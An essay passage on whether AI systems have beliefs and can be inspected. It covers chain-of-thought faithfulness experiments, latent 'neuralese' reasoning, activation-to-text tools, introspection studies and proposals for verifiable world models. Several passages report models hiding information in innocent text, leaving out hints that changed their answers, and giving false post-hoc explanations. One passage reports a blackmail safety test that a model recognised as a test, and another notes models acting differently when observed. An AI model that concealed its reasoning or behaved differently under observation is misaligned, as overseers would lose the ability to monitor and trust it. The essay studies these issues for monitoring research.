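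Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms for changing beliefs apply to present models. They see no clear sense in which a language model has evidence, and they regard editing its weights as something done to the model, not a response to reasons. Their argument is less convincing for changes within a conversation. When a user reports that the airport road has closed and the model plans another route, the message seems to serve as evidence.

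Their account makes belief depend on a state's function, not on whether the state is a sentence, but it is hard to apply in practice because a model that contradicts itself may have failed to be coherent or may have learned accurately from contradictory text. To tell these apart, Hofweber and some of the same colleagues trained a model from scratch on text whose inconsistency they could control. The model's probabilities tracked the inconsistency of the text. They think this largely supports the idea that norms of rationality influence a model, but a system that merely copied the statistics of its text would produce the same result.

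## Reasoning written out in words

Most capable language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and these sentences are obvious candidates for the states that the process view requires. Agents built on these models also write notes, which they later read and act on. AI systems are again using sentences of the kind McCarthy wanted, although no programmer supplied them.

### How a chain of thought works

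A chain of thought is text that a model writes before giving its answer. Suppose a traveller's gate closes at 8:30, and the drive takes forty minutes if they leave before seven and an hour if they leave later. Asked when to leave, the model might write that a forty-minute drive means leaving at 7:50, that 7:50 is after seven, so the drive will take an hour, and that the traveller should leave by 7:30.

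The model chooses each token of this text by passing numbers up through a fixed series of layers (36 in the small model Qwen3-4B). A layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but nothing flows back down. The model's depth therefore limits how many steps can build on one another before it has to choose a token, as Hashim explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). Writing out intermediate results gets around this limit. Once "7:50" is written, it enters the bottom layer, and the model can use all its layers again to compare 7:50 with seven o'clock. The text serves as working memory, but only while it stays in the prompt.

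An agent that works for hours produces more text than a prompt can hold, so developers let it save notes and plans in files. MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves text between the prompt and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. Files also give the agent something like the Tell service, which a language model lacks. A user can add "the airport road is closed" to the notes, and the agent can read it the next day.

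Whether reasoning written out in words restores the logical picture depends on Smith's two conditions. Outsiders must naturally read some part of the system as a statement of what it knows, and that same part must help cause what the system does.

A chain of thought is in English, so it seems to meet the readability condition easily. But unlike a knowledge base, which contains only what the agent holds true, it also contains guesses, suppositions and plans. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that knowing which proposition a system represents isn't enough, because the system might believe it, want it or only suppose it. The sentence "The road is closed" could express any of these attitudes. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have also shown that models can hide information in innocent-looking text.

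### Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

Testing the causal condition requires experiments. Written reasoning might help even if its content didn't matter, since every extra token, even a dot, gives the network another pass through its layers. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with an agent that had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had switched without giving the new setting, so the agent had to work it out from the history. When the model Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned in writing first.

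In 400 saved situations, the error rate was 49% without reasoning, 47% with a row of dots as long as the reasoning, and 6% with the reasoning, so its content clearly mattered. Mouseli and Moayedi then made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning written for the locked history, the agent never moved the locked file. With the reasoning written for the unlocked history, it moved the file in 43 pairs when it was locked and 45 when it was unlocked. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, behaved similarly in this test but hardly responded to swaps when the lock had switched in the meantime.

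When they changed only the sentences stating whether the file was locked, the agent's choice changed in only one pair. The rest of the passage still contained the agent's conclusions and plan. One would expect such an edit to matter more in a knowledge base, but a logical agent would also act on a stored conclusion until something like Doyle's truth maintenance system withdrew it. The effect of giving the agent an accurate table of every lock is harder to reconcile with the logical picture. Placed just before the command, the table lowered the error rate only from 49% to 32%, and the agent often moved files that the table listed as locked.

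A single step affects the answer more when each step depends on the one before. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models invented facts linking made-up names and asked them to follow two to six links, stating each one. When they replaced one stated name with another, Qwen3-4B switched to the answer that the replacement implied in 88.2% of cases. When they left the words unchanged and replaced only the activations at that step, the model gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations in a random place.

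Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning, since the model may just reread the altered words. But working memory is supposed to be reread, so the higher figure is arguably the relevant one for Smith's condition. The lower figure may also reflect the limits of the method, because replacing the activations for the original fact in the question worked only 83% of the time. The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B give more cause for doubt, because among problems it had answered correctly, the share of steps that passed the activation test fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six.

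Models also keep writing after their answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer, using only cases in which reasoning had made a clear difference. Typically, a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one. This happened after 13% to 23% of the text in Gemma 4, depending on the set of problems, and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B. On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B's answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when a fifth of the numbers before that sentence were altered, compared with 95% when a fifth of the numbers after it were altered.

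Much of the later text reads as doubt and double-checking. Scalena and colleagues call it epiphenomenal, meaning it has no effect. That is a little too strong, because altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. Even a real check would leave the answer unchanged if it found no mistake.

### Notes that go out of date

Saved notes bring back the problem of belief revision. Mouseli and Moayedi found that deleting their agent's reasoning after each turn did little harm in eight-turn runs, since the agent could reason again from the full history. In sixteen-turn runs, keeping the old reasoning lowered the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

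Old notes led to more errors when the facts changed. In 75 cases, a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and a new message then announced that its lock had switched. An agent that answered directly moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with its notes, but in only 10 without them. AGM's Success postulate requires an agent to accept new information, but this agent often acted on the old note despite having the new message. Reasoning afresh reduced the 31 errors to 21. Numbering the announcements helped further, apparently because the agent had been confusing new ones with old ones.

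An agent may also fail to notice that someone has tampered with its reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that recent models could detect such changes only slightly better than chance, and were no better with their own reasoning than with another model's.

### Influences that models leave out

A chain of thought can help cause an answer and still omit another of its causes. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

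Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint, averaging 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people.

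These percentages depend partly on the grading. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, about one time in ten, even the best model did not mention a hint that had changed its answer. A checker can find a missing premise in a formal derivation, but a chain of thought that omits one may look complete, because the network can supply the premise in its activations without writing it down.

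Asking the model afterwards is less reliable still. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, requested lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning telling it to leave him out, giving either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him. Across 50 such requests, the results were:

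| Model | Expected item still listed: extreme reason | Expected item still listed: plausible reason | Inserted reason admitted: extreme | Inserted reason admitted: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted thought, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the inserted thought had a large effect. The explanations usually gave some other reason, such as wanting a variety of fields. An explanation written afterward is new text with its own causes, and it can be wrong even when the earlier reasoning did produce the answer.

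### Reasoning in activations

Developers can build a model that feeds its activations back into itself instead of turning every intermediate result into a word. Researchers call this latent reasoning or, informally, "neuralese". It is attractive because a list of several thousand activations can carry far more information than a token, which carries at most 17 bits if the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

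*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments on models of this kind. A trained mapping could partly match the models' internal vectors to written steps. Removing the early vectors harmed performance, and small changes in chosen directions could reverse the answer. The vectors therefore meet the causal condition, but nobody would naturally read them as statements.

A less drastic design, recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before the model chooses a token. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind Astra would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim identifies the technique as recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny this but said Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If his figure is right, Astra still has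 to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

Models without recurrence can also come to depend less on writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with certain architectures, and models better at predicting text, could solve more problems without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over the contents of its chain of thought. OpenAI expects both trends to make written reasoning less informative as models improve.

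Fully latent reasoning would remove the written sentences, but a network could still hold an intermediate result, such as the 7:50 departure, and use it to reach the next one. On the process view, that might be enough to count as reasoning, although an outsider would have to establish from the network's activations that it was happening.

### A proof that a computer can check

What an agent produces can be far easier to check than its reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step.

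The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. They had established that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the files compile without errors and prove exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker went through the whole exported proof in under half an hour.

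Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found no errors in further checks and began writing an account that people could read. By 22 November his draft was 265 pages long. It reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen further claims but proved none of them outright, relying for now on the Lean version.

The Lean proof that Claude produced is made of explicit sentences, and anyone who knows the language can read any one of them. But the sentences are about mathematics, and they don't record the ideas Claude tried and abandoned, or why it tried them. The file would pass the same checks if someone had typed it at random. Nobody could seriously attribute 17 million correct lines to luck, so something in the process must have kept track of what follows from what. The checks justify the theorem, but they don't show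 what form that tracking took.

Few decisions can be checked this well. A program can confirm that leaving at 7:30 follows from the closing time and the length of the drive, but it can't confirm that the drive will take an hour.

### Joining a network to a logical reasoner

Some systems check proof steps while they search for a proof. A trained network proposes steps, the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects them, and the system keeps those that pass. Lean's timeline of such work includes the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AxiomProver, which solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for university students. The network can work in any way, because Lean rejects invalid steps.

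Belle describes two other ways of combining networks with logic. One treats a network's outputs as degrees of truth in logical formulas. If a camera network gives "the road is open" a value of 0.6 and another network gives "the car is at home" 0.4, a common rule assigns "the road is open and the car is at home" the smaller value, 0.4. A reasoner can then combine what the networks have learned with stored general rules.

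The other adds a logical constraint to training. Developers might penalise the trained agent whenever it assigns a high probability to driving while the car is somewhere else. Belle reports that networks usually need less data to learn a constraint this way than from examples, and that some designs guarantee that the network always satisfies it. Like Rosenschein and Kaelbling's circuits, the finished network can follow a rule that is written out only in its designers' specification.

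A system can also be designed so that its written reasoning determines its answer. In Faithful CoT, a method by Qing Lyu and colleagues that Young describes, a language model translates a question into a program in Python or the logic language Datalog, and running the program produces the answer. The program meets both of Smith's conditions, since people can read it and the answer depends on it. However, the language model still does the translation, and if it turns "slow after seven" into "slow before seven", the program will calculate the wrong time to leave.

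## Whether a rational agent must be open to inspection

A person who reads that program can find the word "before" where "after" belongs and correct it. If a trained network makes the same mistake in its activations, the traveller may keep missing flights while nobody can work out why. Some philosophers would conclude that the network is not fully rational, and others only that people have less reason to rely on it.

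### What inspection involves

Inspecting a representation means determining its content (what it stands for) and its causal role (how it affects what the agent does). The inspector can be an outsider, such as a researcher using a probe, or the agent itself.

An agent can use a representation without inspecting it. If the trained agent chooses the motorway whenever its lateness activation is high, it uses that activation. To inspect it, the agent would also have to register that it takes the traveller to be late, so that it could report or question this. People often use information they can't inspect. For example, someone can catch a ball without being able to say where they expected it to land.

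An examiner may learn what an agent's internal state represents without learning whether the agent uses it. Arghal and colleagues used probes to recover a rough map from a language model's activations, but their interventions didn't establish that the model used the map. Conversely, a researcher who switches off one unit and finds that the agent then misses every flight knows that the unit matters, but not what it represents.

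Inspection can also be unreliable, especially for rare states. Suppose a probe for lateness is right 95% of the time, whether the traveller is late or early. If the traveller is late on one morning in a hundred, about five in six of the probe's "late" readings are false. A probe for an intention to deceive would have the same problem if the intention were rare.

### Criticism, explanation and reflection

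One argument for requiring inspection starts from the idea that people can reason with a rational agent. Robert Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, describes belief as part of a practice of giving and asking for reasons. People can't tell an agent which of its beliefs is wrong unless they can find out what it believes.

A critic can often correct an agent without knowing why it acted as it did. A friend can tell a driver that the road ahead is closed without knowing which beliefs led the driver to choose it, and the driver can turn round as long as he understands the objection. Knowing the cause matters more when the same mistake keeps recurring. A language model may accept a correction but repeat the error in its next conversation. To remove the error permanently, a developer then has to find its source.

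People often can't say why they did what they did, which counts against another argument, that a rational agent can explain its actions. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all said no when the researchers asked whether it had influenced them.

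If rationality required accurate reports of every influence, nearly everyone would therefore be irrational. The experiment is weaker evidence against a less demanding requirement, because the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair. Someone who has just added up a bill can usually describe the steps correctly. Perhaps a rational agent needs to know its reasons only when it has deliberately worked something out.

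The best argument that a rational agent must be able to inspect itself is based on reflection. Christine Korsgaard holds that people can step back from a belief or desire and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act. Tyler Burge argues that this kind of critical reasoning requires people to know their own thoughts, since they can't deliberately reconsider a belief without knowing they hold it.

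Hilary Kornblith replies that reflection is another way of forming beliefs, and it may be less reliable than whatever it checks. If an agent had to reflect on every belief before accepting it, it would also have to reflect on the beliefs formed in reflection, and so on without end. An agent can also change its mind without any beliefs about its beliefs. The wet-ground circuit updates its memory cell when the sun comes out, and AGM's postulates don't require an agent to know what it believes. Reflection adds the ability to doubt a belief because of where it came from, which would have helped Mouseli and Moayedi's agent when it acted on old notes after the facts had changed. That ability is valuable, but these replies make it hard to treat it as a minimum requirement for a rational agent.

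If rationality depended on what outsiders could read inside an agent, a network could become more rational just because a researcher thought of better labels for a probe. Researchers could read Othello-GPT's internal board accurately with linear probes only after Nanda and colleagues changed the probes' labels, though the network itself hadn't changed.

A defender who required only that someone could inspect the agent in principle would exclude almost nothing, because an examiner with unlimited time and access to every weight could work out what any network does. Requiring that the agent be able to inspect itself avoids this difficulty, because what an agent can determine about itself doesn't depend on anyone else's tools.

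Reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, think a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer knows nothing about that process. Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour thought the belief irrational, since from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch. But Norman could write down his hunches and count how many turn out true. He would then have a reason to rely on them without learning how they arise.

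### Rationality and justified trust

Norman's record would also give other people a reason to trust him. A person's trust is justified by the evidence they have, so better inspection tools can justify more trust in an agent that hasn't changed. Similarly, an engineer's survey can make it reasonable to drive a lorry across a bridge without making the bridge stronger. Inspection may therefore matter a great deal for trust even if rationality doesn't require it.

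Trust does not always require inspection, either. Doctors relied on results when they prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise counts several kinds of evidence. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence.

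Test results alone are not enough when failures are rare and serious. If an agent completes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble real use, and an agent that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently during tests. Inspecting how the agent works internally could provide evidence that more trials can't.

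### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers proposes to make such inspection continuous. A "thought logging" system would take the details of an AI system's computations, with facts about its surroundings where they matter, and produce a running list of what the system believes, wants and considers probable. Chalmers illustrates the format with a chess move. For the trained agent, part of a log might look like this:

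```
06:55  Goal: the traveller is at the gate by 8:30
06:55  Judgement (probability 0.7): the motorway is jammed
06:55  Judgement (probability 0.9): the side road takes under an hour
06:56  Goal: take the side road
06:56  Action: take the side road
```

An extended version, "reason logging", would link the judgement that the motorway is jammed to the goal it helped produce. "Mechanism logging" would identify the activations responsible for each entry. No log could be complete, because an agent that believes the motorway is jammed is arguably also disposed to believe endlessly many statements such as "the motorway is jammed or the moon is made of cheese". Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or letting the user search for entries of a certain kind.

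The idea goes back to a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher David Lewis, in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a human brain, but a developer can read every number in a neural network.

Existing tools supply only parts of a log. A probe looks for a proposition that a researcher chose in advance, so it can't reveal a belief nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They re-express a network's activations using a few active units out of a very large number, and many of the units seem to correspond to single concepts. One trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. But a list of active concepts doesn't show what the model believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may represent an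 instruction to kill humans or one not to. One unit was active when the model flattered users, which could reflect a goal of flattering them or just a habit.

Some researchers have recovered whole propositions. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to determine which name went with which country. Together the probes could produce propositions such as `LivesIn(Greg, Italy)`, but only for a few prescribed kinds of fact.

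Chalmers doesn't assume that AI systems have minds. He thinks even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature in some sense, and a log could record goals and representations in this weak sense. He also accepts that a sophisticated system could evade its log, and that logging an AI system with moral status might one day violate its privacy.

### Several logs for one agent

A more basic worry is that two different logs might fit an agent equally well. If the agent takes the side road, one log could list the reason as an expected traffic jam, and another as a liking for the scenery. Chalmers concedes that theories that identify a state's content by how a system uses it often leave such matters undetermined.

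Evidence from inside the agent rules out some explanations of its behaviour. Suppose researchers find an activation that rises when the motorway is jammed, and the agent takes the side road whenever they raise it. The agent is then unlikely to be choosing the side road for the scenery. But the log entry could still be "the motorway is jammed", "a traffic report mentioned a jam" or "avoid the motorway", because raising the activation would have the same effect in all three cases.

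Changing the agent's task can show whether an activation means "the motorway is jammed" or "avoid the motorway." If a journalist asks for a ride to the nearest traffic jam, an agent that believes the motorway is jammed should take the motorway, while an agent with the instruction to avoid it should still do so. If the agent learns that the traffic report was a hoax, it should lose any belief in the jam but keep its record of what the report said.

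Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that all such readings need this kind of support. They criticise the common procedure of listing the features of a belief, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements, and then looking for an internal state that has them. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. Belief depends on the evidence and should stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A traveller who believes that a drive takes forty minutes may plan for an hour when catching a flight, because missing it would be expensive, but allow only forty minutes when meeting a friend for coffee. Like beliefs, accepted claims guide action, arise in many subjects and fit together reasonably well, so a state could meet the usual requirements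 without being a belief.

Friedman and Duede borrow an argument from neuroscience. In 2017, John Krakauer and colleagues pointed out that researchers need to know what an animal does before they can tell what its parts are for, and that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment and suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

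Their argument shows that a probe's accuracy on one set of labelled sentences isn't enough evidence of belief. It doesn't show that inspection is unnecessary, and they don't claim that it is. A researcher could keep the evidence about a drive fixed, make the consequences of being late worse, and see whether a probe's reading changes along with the plan. If only the plan changes, the probe is probably measuring something closer to belief than to acceptance. Behaviour alone may also mislead if a model acts differently under observation, a possibility that Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

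### Translating activations into text

Recent tools produce something more like Chalmers's log. *LatentQA*, for example, describes a language model that answers open-ended questions about another model's activations. To train such a model, researchers need examples in which they already have some idea of what the activations contain.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such examples. They use two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h (here a whole list of numbers from one layer) in place of a word and writes a short description, z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average of:

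`‖h − R(z)‖²`

Here R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and the formula measures its squared distance from h. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery.

The descriptions helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

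Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions of activations to test whether what they described affected the model's behavior. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the model had been told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

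The tool is also relevant to whether researchers can trust test results. In one safety test, the model is given information that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and less common when researchers made the tests more realistic.

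The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure reliability only for claims about the text, because they had no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

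Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training target itself. A description can pick out an activation without being true of it, much as "the car outside number twelve" picks out a car without describing its engine. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "Tuesday" when the traveller was late, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Tuesday" back into the lateness activation. The reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was false.

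Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that their training target doesn't force descriptions to be meaningful. They begin training with ordinary summaries and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. They found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to the reconstructions, which makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely. But a consistently false description could survive translation, because a false "Tuesday" would work just as well as "mardi".

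Šekrst and Geld also question what the interventions establish. The state that differs between tests and ordinary use might be a belief that the model is being tested, or it might register that the prompt looks artificial. The edited activation in the odd-number experiment could encode a belief about the reward, an instruction, or a tendency towards certain answers. The same alternatives arise for the activation about the motorway, and varying the task could help to tell them apart here too.

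Later work has tried to make the descriptions more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training, descriptions predicted behaviour better but also included more unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards the verbalizer for narrowing the range of activations that fit a description, rather than for recovering a single activation. This kept the improvement in prediction while limiting the growth of false details. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method.

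The system in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) writes example texts intended to produce a given pattern of activation, instead of describing the pattern. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it. The system found working examples for 89% of the sparse-autoencoder units that Feng held back for testing. The check shows whether a text produces the pattern, but a person still has to decide which feature of the text is responsible.

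### Asking the model about its own states

If an agent could report its own states accurately, we would not need another way to interpret them. But it is hard to show that a report depends on the state it describes. For example, a model may report that it is thinking about bread only because the word appeared in the conversation.

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts. They trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, so that both had the same evidence. The first model still predicted its own responses better, which suggests it had some information about itself that wasn't in the evidence. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks.

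Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested the connection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (*Transformer Circuits Thread*, 2025). Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about. The model had to report the thought before writing anything that could reveal the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. Lindsey interprets this as evidence that language models can introspect.

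In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word at the start of the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to write the word, the model usually answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, the model more often answered that it had meant to write the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not just on the text, but this also made it possible to deceive the model about its own intentions.

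A model may be able to report only a small part of what it computes. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a limited set of representations that a model can report, deliberately control and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this with the difference between the thoughts people can put into words and the processing that lets them recognise a face. If the comparison holds, models have some capacity for the kind of reflection that Burge describes but, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, cannot report some of the processes that shape their answers.

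### From full explanation to useful monitoring

Researchers once hoped to explain entire networks by breaking them into parts that people could understand. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its main effort to safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team judged that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

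The need for inspection is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic about full explanation. One reason for studying sparse autoencoders was the belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for this. Almost none of the units in the last layer of an early image-recognition network seemed to have a clear meaning, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training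 data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that units in language models also have short descriptions that help predict when they are active. Cammarata presents the wider claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each unit responds to wouldn't by itself show what the model believes.

### Proposals for explicit world models

Some safety researchers would rather build a readable model of the world than search for one inside a trained network. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system with three parts besides the AI being controlled. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must produce a checkable proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification if the world model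 is right.

The AI can remain an unreadable network because the proof is about its behavior. People would inspect the world model and the specification instead. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help write both, which is more realistic now that AI systems can produce proofs millions of lines long.

However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's method had the same limit, since a machine in a storeroom no longer counts as knowing that the light is on if bulbs can burn out. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof, but it can't confirm that a formal model includes everything important about roads. Davis's egg problem shows how much even a simple task can involve.

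A careful designer can allow for ignorance by using ranges instead of exact probabilities, but this makes the agent perform somewhat worse. Suppose the world model gives only a range of 10% to 60% for the chance of a jam on the motorway, and a jam means missing the flight. The verifier can then guarantee only a 40% chance of arriving in time. If the specification requires 80%, the agent is not allowed to take the motorway, even if the true chance of success is 90%. A trained network without this restriction could learn from experience that the motorway is usually clear.

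Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the available data, ideally in terms people can understand. The other answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. If two theories are equally probable given the traffic records and imply a 20% and a 60% chance of a jam, the answer should be 40%. The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for a separate agent, blocking any action it considers too likely to cause harm.

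This design would make the theories easier to inspect than the weights of an ordinary language model. The calculation would be harder to inspect than the theories, because a trained network would have to approximate the answer when it is impossible to consider every theory. Bengio and colleagues deliberately give up agency. Their system could estimate the chance of a traffic jam and explain the estimate, but a person or another AI system would have to decide when to leave for the airport.
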